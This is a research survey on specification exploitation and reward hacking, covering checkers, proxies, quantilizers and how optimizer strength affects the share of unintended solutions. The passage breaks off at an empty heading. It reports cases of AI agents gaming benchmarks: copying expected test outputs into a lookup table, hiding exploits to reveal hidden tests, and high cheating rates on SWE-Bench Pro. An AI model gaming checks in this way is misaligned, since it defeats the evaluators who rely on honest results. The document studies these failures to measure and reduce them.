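# Specification exploitation and optimizer strength in formal settings

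## Formal specifications and the two views of their exploitation

A formal specification is a machine-checkable condition that a solution must meet. It may be a suite of tests for a program, a logical formula that relates a program's output to its input, or the statement of a theorem to be proved. A search procedure proposes candidate solutions, and a second program, the checker, accepts or rejects each one. The search procedure may be an evolutionary algorithm that mutates code, an enumeration of all short programs, or a language model that writes proofs. The checker may be a test runner, a solver (a program that decides whether a logical formula can hold), or a proof checker.

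In this arrangement, the search procedure only has to produce something the checker accepts. It does not have to represent what the specification's author wanted, and it sometimes produces something useless that passes. Researchers have collected such cases for decades, but they have done much less to settle whether the problem grows as search gets stronger.

### The empty list

Suppose a programmer wants a sorting program and specifies only that the output list must be in order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this condition, because an empty list has no elements to be out of order, and the checker is right to accept it. The standard remedy is to add a second condition. *Loop invariants* (2012) gives the full specification of sorting as `sorted(a)` together with `perm(a, old a)`, where `perm` requires the output to contain the same elements as the input,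 each the same number of times. The empty-list program then fails on every non-empty input.

This has happened at least twice. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In one, GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty programs by mutating their code until the tests pass, got a sorting program to pass by making it always return an empty list. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for code plus a machine-checkable proof that the code met them. One model's code for sorting and removing duplicates also returned the empty list, and the model proved that this met the specification.

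An accepted solution is one that passes the checker. It is an intended solution if it also does what whoever wrote the specification wanted, and an unintended solution otherwise. Specification exploitation means that a search procedure returns an unintended solution, whether or not the procedure has anything like intent. GenProg plainly had none, and Bursuc and colleagues describe their models as "correctly" giving trivial answers where the specifications were weak.

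### A sound check and a faithful specification

A passed check can mislead for two easily confused reasons. The checker may be unsound, so that it accepts a solution that does not meet the specification. Or the specification may be unfaithful, so that a solution meets it without doing what its author wanted. The empty list exploited an unfaithful specification, so a better checker would not have helped. Unsoundness can come from commands such as `sorry` and `assume(false)`, which let a writer skip a proof obligation in the proof languages that Bursuc and colleagues used. The benchmark needed a separate script to reject answers that relied on these commands.

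A machine can certify soundness much further than it can certify faithfulness. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, attribute this to a regress, which they derive from Fetzer's 1988 critique of program verification. To check by machine that a formal statement S matches an informal question Q, someone must first formalize Q as S′. But whether S′ matches Q is the same problem again. The regress stops only when a person judges that a formal object has a particular informal meaning.

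The argument seems right about certification, but a machine can still find evidence of a mismatch, for instance by searching for an obviously wrong program that meets the specification. *SWE-Proof* (2026) uses this approach in a project where language models fix real software issues with machine-checked proofs. One auditing model tries to write a wrong implementation that the specification would accept, and another looks for scenarios where the specification conflicts with the original request. Across roughly 3,000 specifications, the audits found a handful of weak ones and no conflicts with the request. That is encouraging, though the auditors were also language models and may share blind spots with the models that wrote the specifications.

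### The strength view

One view, which can be called the strength view, is that stronger search returns more unintended solutions. Part of its appeal is the counting argument that a loose specification admits far more unintended solutions than intended ones. But the view originated in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Designers can rarely write down the reward they care about, so they train the agent on a proxy.

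Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when a proxy can be gamed at all. Let J₁(π) be the value of a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) under the true reward, and J₂(π) its value under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

so that moving from π′ to π raises the proxy and lowers the true value. Their example is a robot that should clean three rooms of equal worth. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic beats cleaning both other rooms, and the pair is hackable. If it rewards the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though the kitchen still earns nothing. The general theorem is bleak. Over the set of all policies that may randomize their actions, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant or both rank every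 policy alike. Over a finite set of policies, less trivial unhackable proxies always exist.

Less of this applies to pass-or-fail specifications than one might expect. The condition "the output is in order" accepts every correct sorting program, so if programs are either right or wrong and none of them randomizes, no wrong program scores above a right one. The condition is therefore unhackable by the definition above, even though it accepts the empty-list program, because that program only ties with the correct ones. If partial credit counts, however, the specification can rank a better program below a worse one. A sorter that errs on one list in a million fails, while the empty-list program passes. When programs tie, the outcome depends on which accepted program the search reaches, and the theorem does not address that. Skalse and colleagues warn that "hackability is far from a guarantee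 of hacking".

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty proxies across four simulated tasks (traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid), trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. They changed the agents' strength mainly by varying the size of their neural networks by two to four orders of magnitude. In selected tasks they also varied training steps, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. The true reward fell as agents grew stronger for five of the nine proxies, and it fell abruptly for four of those five. In one traffic task the proxy was average speed, while the designers wanted short commutes. Agents with small networks merged their car onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Agents with large networks parked it on the ramp,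 which kept the more numerous highway cars at full speed but left the parked car's passengers stuck.

The other four proxies did not have this effect. In one version of Riverraid, for example, larger agents flew more skilfully, and the true score rose along with the proxy.

In both of these studies the proxy was a formula that somebody wrote. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied a proxy learned from data, the usual arrangement when developers train language models on human preferences. To avoid paying for human judgements they let one large reward model stand in for the truth (the "gold" score) and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimized against the imitations, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy likes best. Let d be the square root of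 the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized model and its starting point, a measure of how far optimization has shifted the model's outputs. The gold score then followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

with constants α and β that depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve climbs, peaks at d = α/2β and falls. Gao and colleagues proposed that formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they went on to n = 60,000.

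The same experiments contain a result that sits badly with a simple strength view. When Gao and colleagues swapped a 1.2-billion-parameter policy for one of 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold score hardly changed. More optimization made things worse. A bigger model did not. (The gold score was itself a model's output, so all of these figures measure how two models come apart, with no human verdict in the loop.)

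Later work on learned rewards has mostly supported this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train no separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived how far a learned proxy can usefully be optimized. With M preference comparisons behind the proxy and a KL budget of K, the attainable gain grows roughly as √min{log M, K}. Optimizing past K ≈ log M gains nothing and risks doing harm, and doubling the usable budget requires squaring the number of comparisons. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where a cheap language model graded answers against a list of criteria, about 39% of newly awarded credit was wrong early in training. That share rose by about 25 percentage points by the end of training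 at all three policy sizes.

In coding agents, greater model capability can reduce exploitation of the specification. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents thirty systems-programming tasks with visible tests for single features and hidden tests for features in combination. Nearly every agent passed the visible tests, and stronger models' scores dropped less on the hidden ones. But letting the same agent search for longer did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores, and often widened it in the worst cases. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that Anthropic's reasoning models gamed their tests less as they solved more problems, with the caveat that the gaming may have moved to harder tasks.

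In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited passing runs on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. Among tasks that all the compared Anthropic models passed, the share with confirmed cheating rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then dropped to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, the share rose from 2% to 68%, then fell to zero with GPT-6 Astra. Luo and colleagues did not hold the test set-ups constant, so these figures don't establish a clean trend. They do rule out the simplest version of the strength view, in which each new model must cheat more than the last. Rates from one setting also can't be assumed to hold in others, since *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that a model's rate of cheating in one kind of game did not predict its rate in another.

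So a claim about "stronger" search means little without a stated measure of strength, because results have differed depending on whether the measure was samples drawn, training steps or model capability.

### The review view

On the rival view, the anecdotes are true but matter little, because in formal settings somebody notices most unintended solutions quickly and repairs the specification with little effort. For example, adding the permutation clause and rerunning the search eliminates the empty list. No known author defends this view explicitly, though there may well be one, and it looks more like a working assumption than a thesis. Lehman and colleagues come closest to stating it when they report that researchers eventually fixed every GenProg case by changing the fitness function (the score that guides the evolution) or by barring certain behaviours. Even Skalse and colleagues grant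 that "reward hacking has usually been avoidable in practice", given some care.

The review view is plausible partly because specifications are short. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten mathematical results with proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checkable mathematics. Kallel and El Louadi measured about 20.6 megabytes of proof and 56 kilobytes of statements in the release. Anyone who trusts the checker can skip the proofs and read only the statements, which make up 0.26% of the text.

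Those statements are short, but checking them takes a lot of work because they rest on 218 definitions written for them, and a reviewer has to compare each definition with its standard meaning. For the result on Connes's rigidity conjecture, a problem about operator algebras, the reviewer has to be a specialist in the field who also reads Lean fluently. Four weeks after the release, mathematicians were still arguing about that result, and OpenAI's records listed the development as reviewed by an AI agent.

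Evidence on the quality of routine review is also mixed. Bursuc and colleagues had a language model compare their translated specifications with the originals, then inspected a random sample of accepted solutions by hand. Roughly 9% of the specifications behind those solutions were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. The benchmark kept some flawed specifications on purpose, so these figures don't directly measure how often the model's check failed, but a quarter is still a lot. Luo and colleagues found that blocking the route an agent had used was not enough, because the protected answers could remain reachable another way. Their final patches held in every new attempt they evaluated. This supports the claim that flaws can be repaired more than the claim that repair takes little effort.

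The two views can both be true, because one concerns how often search returns unintended solutions and the other concerns how many of them survive review. In a hypothetical case where stronger search raises the unintended solutions from 2 to 20 in every 100 accepted, and review catches 90% of them throughout, the number that reaches the user rises from 0.2 to 2 even though review is as effective as before. The review view is therefore reassuring as search improves only if review also improves or the share of unintended solutions stays the same. This matters a great deal for guaranteed-safe AI, which would base the safety of an AI system on a proof that it meets a formal specification.

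### What formal settings can and cannot test

Formal settings are a good place to test the strength view because an experimenter can fix the specification, vary only the strength of the search and count the exploits it finds. A specification is also written text, so its flaws can be located. When a search procedure returns an empty list, anyone can rerun the checker, confirm that it worked properly and identify the missing clause. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, both the proxy and the true objective were neural networks, and nobody could point to the line where the proxy went wrong.

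However, exact checking determines only whether a solution is accepted. Deciding whether an accepted solution was intended still takes judgement, and people can disagree. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, two authors independently labelled 39 passing runs as legitimate or unearned and agreed on 34. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although a correction better suited to samples where one label dominates gives 0.74.

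The tasks are also unrepresentative, because someone could write a precise condition for them. Designers cannot do that for commuting or public health, so a low unintended share in theorem proving would not show that looser objectives are safe.

The record also lacks evidence both for and against the review view. Lehman and colleagues had to solicit their anecdotes through mailing lists, because researchers tend to fix the bug, refocus the experiment and tell the story only in talks or over drinks. Cases that someone quickly caught and fixed, which would support the review view, are therefore underreported. Cases that nobody noticed would count against it, and they are missing too.

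## The ratio of unintended to intended solutions

Part of the dispute between the strength view and the review view is arithmetic. Suppose a procedure makes up to n attempts at one task and returns the first one the checker accepts. Let c be the probability that an attempt yields an intended solution, and u the probability that it yields an unintended one. The checker rejects all other attempts, so each attempt is rejected with probability 1 − u − c. Suppose for now that the attempts are independent.

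The procedure returns an unintended solution on attempt k only if the first k − 1 attempts fail and attempt k yields an unintended solution. That has probability (1 − u − c)^(k−1) · u. Adding these up for k = 1 to n gives

P(unintended solution returned) = [u/(u + c)] · [1 − (1 − u − c)^n].

The same sum with c in place of u on top gives the probability of returning an intended solution. The second bracket is the chance of returning anything at all. Dividing by it leaves the unintended share:

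u/(u + c).

The number of attempts has dropped out. With c = 0.10 and u = 0.01, a single attempt returns something 11% of the time and a hundred attempts almost always do, but in both cases one returned solution in eleven is unintended. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the same formula for language models that draw many answers and submit a random one of those the checker accepts. (Picking at random among accepted answers is equivalent to taking the first, because the order of independent draws carries no information.)

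If strength means more attempts at one task, the strength view is wrong about the share of solutions that are unintended, though it is right about their number. Over 100 such tasks, the expected number of unintended solutions rises from 1 to about 9 because the procedure returns more solutions of both kinds. Extra attempts don't lower the share either, so no search budget compensates for a weak specification.

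### More attempts bring in harder tasks

People usually run a search on more than one task. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with c = 0.10 and u = 0.01, and half are hard, with c = 0 and u = 0.001. On the hard tasks, the proposer never finds the intended solution, but it occasionally finds an unintended one that passes.

| Attempts per task | Easy tasks with an accepted solution | Hard tasks with an accepted solution | Unintended share of all accepted solutions |
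|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 69% | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 44% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 55% |

The unintended share of accepted solutions is 9% on easy tasks and 100% on hard ones, regardless of the number of attempts, n. The overall share rises with n because the easy tasks are solved first, leaving only hard ones. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 adds about 27 accepted solutions per 100 tasks, all of them unintended.

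Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that the more attempts a language model made at writing short Python programs, the more of its accepted programs were wrong. They accepted programs that passed the original test suite of HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, then checked them with a much larger suite. Task difficulty was strongly bimodal. Models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, and on the rest they produced wrong programs that passed the original tests.

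They also fitted a two-type model to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model. In the fit, 58% of tasks were easy, Llama wrote a correct program 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones, and the tests accepted a quarter of wrong programs. With those numbers, 16% of programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong, as are 42% of those accepted on the second and 58% on the third. The share rises so sharply because one rejection lowers the chance that the task is easy from 58% to 17%. A solution that took many attempts therefore deserves more suspicion than one accepted on the first, even though both passed the same tests.

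This gives a stopping rule. If a wrong solution does L times as much harm as a right one does good, another attempt is worthwhile only while the unintended share among solutions accepted on that attempt is below 1/(1 + L). Under the fitted model with L = 1, sampling should stop after two attempts, even if computation is free. In the measured data, with L = 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models that Stroebl and colleagues plotted. The share of wrong programs rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and the researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference.

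### Choosing the best-scoring solution

Many search procedures continue after finding an accepted candidate. A superoptimizer looks for the fastest program equivalent to a given one, and many program synthesizers prefer the shortest program that fits. Such a procedure examines all n attempts and returns the accepted candidate with the best score, so n matters even on a single task.

Suppose that one in ten unintended solutions to the easy task is a degenerate program that is shorter than any correct one, such as the sorter that returns an empty list. Each attempt then produces a degenerate program with probability 0.001, and 1,000 attempts produce at least one with probability 63%. A procedure that returns the shortest accepted program will return a degenerate one whenever one appears. If length is otherwise unrelated to correctness, the unintended share rises from 9% at one attempt to about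 66% at 1,000, and approaches 100% with more attempts. Selecting the shortest program can also lower the unintended share. If instead one *intended* solution in a hundred is the shortest of all, the share falls from 9% at one attempt to about 3% at 1,000.

Iyengar proves that, in general, the share converges to its value among the top-scoring candidates, and the average accepted candidate stops mattering. Whether intended or unintended solutions score highest has to be tested empirically, and he found cases of both. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, submitting the answer that scored highest on a combination of many weak checkers was right 86–93% of the time, against roughly 81% for accept-or-reject selection by language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same scoring method was right about 43% of the time, below the 46–49% for a single judge's verdict.

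Unlike those scores, length and speed are not meant to measure correctness. It is reasonable to prefer a short program because it may be more likely to capture the general rule. But when a specification omits a requirement, a program that skips the work needed to meet it is usually both shorter and faster. Choosing by speed should therefore favour unintended solutions exactly when the specification has a gap. One remedy is to stop ranking candidates once they pass. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) cites work in which such a variant, based on rejection sampling, reduced the tendency of best-of-n to stop improving as n grows.

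### A better proposer

Replacing the proposer with a more capable one changes both u and c. The unintended share depends only on the ratio of u to c, so it rises if u grows by a larger factor than c and falls if u grows by a smaller one.

For ordinary programming, the evidence mostly favours the more capable model. Stroebl and colleagues found that on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of simple programming tasks, programs that passed the tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. A weak model therefore sometimes cannot match a strong one however many attempts it makes, because its accuracy can never exceed c/(u + c), and a strong model may beat that figure with a single attempt.

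Iyengar reports a seemingly opposite result, that wrong programs from stronger models passed HumanEval's original tests far more often, at a rate of 31% for GPT-4o and 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model. The two results are compatible because Iyengar measures the fraction of wrong programs that are accepted, while the unintended share is the fraction of accepted programs that are wrong. Suppose, with invented accuracies, that a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, that the tests accept every correct program, and that wrong programs pass at Iyengar's two rates. For the weak model, u = 0.9 × 0.015 = 0.0135, which gives an unintended share of 12%. For the strong model, u = 0.1 × 0.31 = 0.031, and the share is 3%. The strong model produces more than twice as many unintended solutions per attempt, but they make up a smaller share of its accepted programs.

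The effect of a stronger proposer depends on the kind of unintended solution. Stroebl and colleagues read ten of the wrong programs that passed. One rounded decimals to whole numbers, one mishandled an empty input, and one was too slow on large inputs. These are failed attempts at the intended program, and a better programmer makes fewer of them. But a weak proposer has almost no chance of finding a loophole that takes ingenuity, such as a contradiction hidden in a theorem's assumptions, so u for these loopholes can only go up as the proposer gets stronger. Results on ordinary bugs are therefore weak evidence about such loopholes.

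Enlarging the space of candidates can also hurt. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, found that program-repair tools with richer search spaces often fixed fewer faults, partly because the tools found wrong patches that passed the tests before they found correct ones.

### A bound that weakens as acceptance gets rarer

So far nothing limits how bad the returned solutions can be. A very general limit does exist. Let H be any class of harmful candidates, for instance programs that delete the user's files, and let A be the event that the checker accepts. Both probabilities refer to a single raw proposal, before any filtering. Then

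P(H | A) = P(H and A)/P(A) ≤ P(H)/P(A),

because a candidate cannot be harmful and accepted more often than it is harmful. The bound assumes nothing about the specification, which may be as badly written as one likes. Filtering multiplies the frequency of harm by at most 1/P(A).

Suppose one proposal in a million is harmful. If the checker accepts one proposal in ten, at most one accepted proposal in 100,000 is harmful. If it accepts one in 10,000, the limit rises to one in 100. If it accepts one in a million, every accepted proposal could be harmful. These limits assume the worst case, in which the checker accepts every harmful proposal. The limit rises as the checker accepts fewer proposals because fewer of the accepted ones are harmless.

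There is a useful way to read the factor 1/P(A): it is the average number of attempts before the first acceptance. The bound is then the frequency of harm in raw proposals multiplied by the amount of search the task demands. Raising the cap n on a task does not loosen it. Moving to a task with a rarer solution does. (The logarithm of 1/P(A) is also the KL divergence between accepted and raw proposals, the quantity whose square root Gao and colleagues used to measure optimization.)

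A loose bound is not evidence of harm, because if the checker rejects harmful and harmless candidates at the same rate, then P(H | A) = P(H) however rare acceptance is. A tight bound requires a proposer whose raw output is mostly harmless, which is plausible for a language model that imitates human programmers but much less plausible for a procedure that enumerates every short program.

### Quantilizers

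Jessica Taylor built a theory of safer optimization on the same inequality in a 2016 paper. Her quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action then becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. According to *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, the expected cost of relying on a quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that of relying on the base distribution when it draws from the top 10%, and at most 100 times when it draws from the top 1%. This holds for any cost that is never negative, including costs nobody thought to write down.

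A search that returns a random accepted solution is a quantilizer with q = P(A), if utility is 1 for passing and 0 for failing. Taylor's designer chooses q to keep the harm tolerable, whereas in a formal search the difficulty of the specification determines q, which may be minute for a hard theorem or a rare optimization. A commenter in the forum discussion *Explained simply quantilizers* observes that best-of-n sampling behaves similarly, since no candidate becomes more than n times as likely as in a single draw.

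Taylor also proved that no strategy with the same limit on cost achieves higher expected utility. *When to use quantilization* explains that concentrating on one action is risky because the hidden cost may lie in an action that the strategy weights far more heavily than the base distribution does. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave a version for an agent that sees false rewards in some states. The agent picks at random among states whose observed reward clears a threshold, so including states with true rewards lowers its chance of picking a corrupt one. Their bound gives no guarantee once corrupt states could fill the whole set above the threshold, which is the same failure as when P(A) falls to P(H).

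Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that the guarantee can fail unless there is a limit on how far an action's true utility can exceed its stated utility. Without that limit, rare windfalls in the base distribution can offset rare disasters, and the quantilizer may select the disasters and miss the windfalls. He also tested the method on three simulated tasks, with human demonstrations as the base distribution. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, and a reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the pure optimizer on the true objective in all three tasks. They beat imitation of the demonstrations only in the hopping task and did somewhat worse in the other two, including the pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied.

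Quantilizers also have a weakness when used repeatedly, as MIRI acknowledges. A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% at each of ten successive decisions can make a particular sequence of choices 10¹⁰ times as likely as it is under the base distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, but has to assume that costs are independent.

### Where the model fails

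For language models, it seems reasonable to assume that repeated attempts at the same problem are independent. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) measured the dependence between them as near zero. Across problems, however, differences in difficulty make attempts succeed and fail together, so the formula 1 − (1 − u − c)^n, computed from average rates, overstates the chance of getting an answer. In an example from Iyengar, Llama 3 8B solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. It actually solves 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

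Attempts in evolutionary search are not independent, because each candidate descends from earlier ones. Let u_k and c_k be the probabilities that attempt k produces an unintended or an intended solution, respectively, given that every earlier attempt failed. The unintended share is then an average of u_k/(u_k + c_k), weighted by the chance that the search ends on attempt k. If this ratio changes during the search, the share depends on n. Showing the proposer the checker's output between attempts has the same effect. A failed test helps the proposer find the fault, which raises c_k, but it may also reveal an expected output that the proposer can copy, which raises u_k. Training a model against the checker also changes both probabilities on later tasks.

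The model also assumes a fixed specification, but Carey notes that designers sometimes patch it after finding an exploit. Suppose intended solutions occur at a rate of c = 0.001 per attempt, and three kinds of unintended solution occur at rates of 0.008, 0.0015 and 0.0005. At first, 91% of accepted solutions are unintended. Excluding the most common kind lowers this to 67%, excluding the next lowers it to 33%, and excluding the last lowers it to zero, provided that the new clauses reject no intended solutions. The average search lengthens from 91 attempts to 1,000, so the general bound on harm gets weaker even though the share of unintended solutions falls.

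This is the most favorable case for the review view, and it depends on someone recognizing each exploit. If reviewers cannot tell the third kind of exploit from an intended solution, they stop patching after two rounds, satisfied with the specification, and one third of the solutions they accept after that are unintended.

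## Measuring optimizer strength and the rate of unintended solutions

Studies disagree on whether stronger search exploits specifications more often, partly because they measure strength differently and partly because they divide the number of unintended solutions by different totals.

### Five measures of strength

| Measure | What the experimenter changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of samples | How many candidates the proposer may submit | The proposer, the specification and the checker |
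| Size of the search space | Which candidates the procedure can express at all | The specification, the checker and usually the time budget |
| Solver time | How long the solver may work on a query before it gives up | The specification and the possible candidates |
| Training steps | The proposer itself, adjusted to pass the checker more often | The checker and the training tasks |
| Model capability | The whole model, including its training data and what its developer rewarded | The tasks and the checker |

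Drawing more samples is the cleanest way to increase optimizer strength because, on any one task, independent draws don't change u (the chance that an attempt yields an unintended solution) or c (the chance that it yields an intended one). Ranking the samples by score complicates this. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that if the scores of right and wrong answers are both normally distributed and the wrong answers' scores vary more widely, the top-scoring answer will eventually be wrong as more samples are drawn, even if right answers score higher on average.

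Enlarging the search space adds both intended and unintended solutions, and the repair tools that Long and Rinard studied often reached the unintended ones first. More solver time could instead lower the share of unintended solutions. Suppose a synthesizer must prove that each candidate meets the condition "the output is in order". A solver can prove this almost instantly for a program that returns an empty list, but the proof for a real sorting routine may exceed a short time limit. With a longer limit, the synthesizer could accept real sorting routines too.

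Training against the checker changes the proposer, so u and c both change. *Countdown-Code* (2026) followed small language models through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then tested them on LeetCode, a different kind of programming problem. In the three models with the highest cheating rates, 10–14% of the programs that passed the visible tests were cheats. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark by Thaman in which reinforcement learning raised the exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9%.

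Model capability is the least controlled of the five, because a new release differs from the last one in size, training data and how hard its developer tried to eliminate cheating.

### More samples against a better model

In experiments by Stroebl and colleagues, two of these measures had opposite effects on the share of unintended solutions for the same tasks. The share of wrong programs among those accepted rose with more attempts and fell with more accurate models. To isolate the effect of attempts, they drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval task from each model, shuffled their order 1,000 times and recorded what a search would have returned after each number of attempts. The advantage of accurate models was larger on tasks with poor tests, which made up 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks they analysed.

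A user can strengthen a search by using a better model or by giving the old one more attempts, but these changes have opposite effects on how much the user should trust an accepted program.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, came close to replicating the effect of repeated attempts in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier accepted an answer, then had human experts re-mark a random sample of the accepted answers. The experts rejected 28% of those that took two attempts, 35% of those that took three or four, and 49% of those that took five to eight. Rao and colleagues also trained models on accepted answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, going from two samples per problem to sixteen tripled the training data, but the average test score fell from 21.7 to 20.7. The drop is small, but three times as much data would normally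 improve the score.

A search that keeps its best-scoring candidate can replace a genuine solution with one that exploits the tests. Zhao and colleagues describe a run in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had to write a C compiler. The search first produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it produced a 2,900-line table of the expected outputs for the visible test programs. The search ranked candidates by visible score, so it kept the table, which passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the hidden ones.

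### Per attempt, per accepted solution, per task

Researchers can divide the number of unintended solutions by the number of attempts, accepted solutions or tasks. Suppose a weaker model has c = 0.02 and u = 0.005, a stronger one has c = 0.30 and u = 0.02, all tasks are equally hard, and each search stops at its first accepted solution.

| Rate of unintended solutions | Weaker model | Stronger model |
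|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | 0.5% | 2% |
| Per accepted solution | 20% | 6% |
| Per task, at most 10 attempts | 4% | 6% |
| Per task, at most 100 attempts | 18% | 6% |

The stronger model's rate of unintended solutions is four times the weaker model's per attempt, but a third of it per accepted solution. Per task, the stronger model's rate is higher with a cap of ten attempts and lower with a cap of a hundred, because the weaker model returns few solutions of any kind without the extra attempts. A user deciding whether to trust a returned program needs the rate per accepted solution, while one who has a fixed list of jobs and must bear any resulting harm needs the rate per task.

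The denominator of a cheating rate can also change from one model to the next, even if the method stays the same. The SWE-Bench Pro audit by Luo and colleagues measured cheating as a share of passed tasks, so a task left the count if a newer model stopped cheating on it and failed. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, which had cheated on 12 of those 13. On the 36 tasks that both models passed, confirmed cheating fell from 67% to 11%, so the change in denominator explains only about 7 points of the overall drop from 73%.

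The choice of numerator matters just as much. Luo and colleagues count cheating as confirmed only when the record shows that the agent knowingly exploited the benchmark. Specification exploitation does not require intent, so their broader category of unearned passes is closer to the share of unintended solutions. The two measures can follow different trends. On the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, confirmed cheating was 9.5% for both Fable models, while unearned passes fell from 48% to 19% (on only 21 tasks).

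Even the wider category fits some cases imperfectly. An agent that copies the official fix from a project's version history submits working code. This is an intended solution for a maintainer who wants the bug fixed, but not for a benchmark designer who wants to measure skill.

### Three scores for one model

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the evaluation environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same test harness. On one task, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

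METR's standard method scores a cheating attempt as a failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40). Discarding those attempts gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400). Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably.

In the notation used above, the success rate on a task is c if cheating counts as failure, c/(1 − u) if the evaluator discards cheating attempts, and c + u if cheating counts as success. These rates are always in order from lowest to highest, and they differ most where cheating is common. If the model always cheats on a task, they are 0, undefined and 1, which is why discarding cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

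METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. The lowest probably understates what Sol can do, because some attempts that ended in cheating might have succeeded without it. METR judged from other benchmark results that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

### Recognizing an unintended solution

Measuring any of these rates requires identifying which accepted solutions are unintended. Held-out tests are the easiest way to do this, but they tend to undercount unintended solutions because a finite test suite misses some faults.

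Comparing a program's output with a reference program's output catches more errors, but the reference has to be correct. The larger suites that Stroebl and colleagues used work this way. On 28 tasks from the MBPP benchmark, the suite rejected every program from every model, mostly because the comparison code crashed on very large numbers, and the researchers dropped those tasks. This was prudent, but the same rule would also discard a task on which every model made the same error and the original tests missed it. Using a reference program also settles questions that the task left open. On one HumanEval task, programs that raised an error on an empty list counted as wrong because the reference returned an empty list.

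A stricter checker can look for flaws in the specification itself. *SpecGuard* (2026) tries to prove that a task's tests contradict its description, in which case any pass is unintended. Using GPT-5.6 Sol on 349 software tasks, each with one planted contradiction, it detected 57% of the contradictions, missed 8%, and was inconclusive on the other 35%. A researcher who treats the inconclusive tasks as sound will undercount flawed tasks. *SpecGuard* also wrongly flagged 6% of the unaltered tasks.

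The remaining option is to have people or language models judge the solutions. Human reviewers disagree with one another, and language models tend to be too lenient. Rao and colleagues' experts rejected 49% of the accepted answers, while two language-model judges rejected 24% and 13%. *ProgramBench* (2026) used nine language-model judges from three families to decide whether models with internet access had cheated while rebuilding programs from scratch. By majority vote, the three stronger models had cheated on 20–36% of tasks, but the judges disagreed on 40–57% of tasks.

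### Tasks with no honest solution

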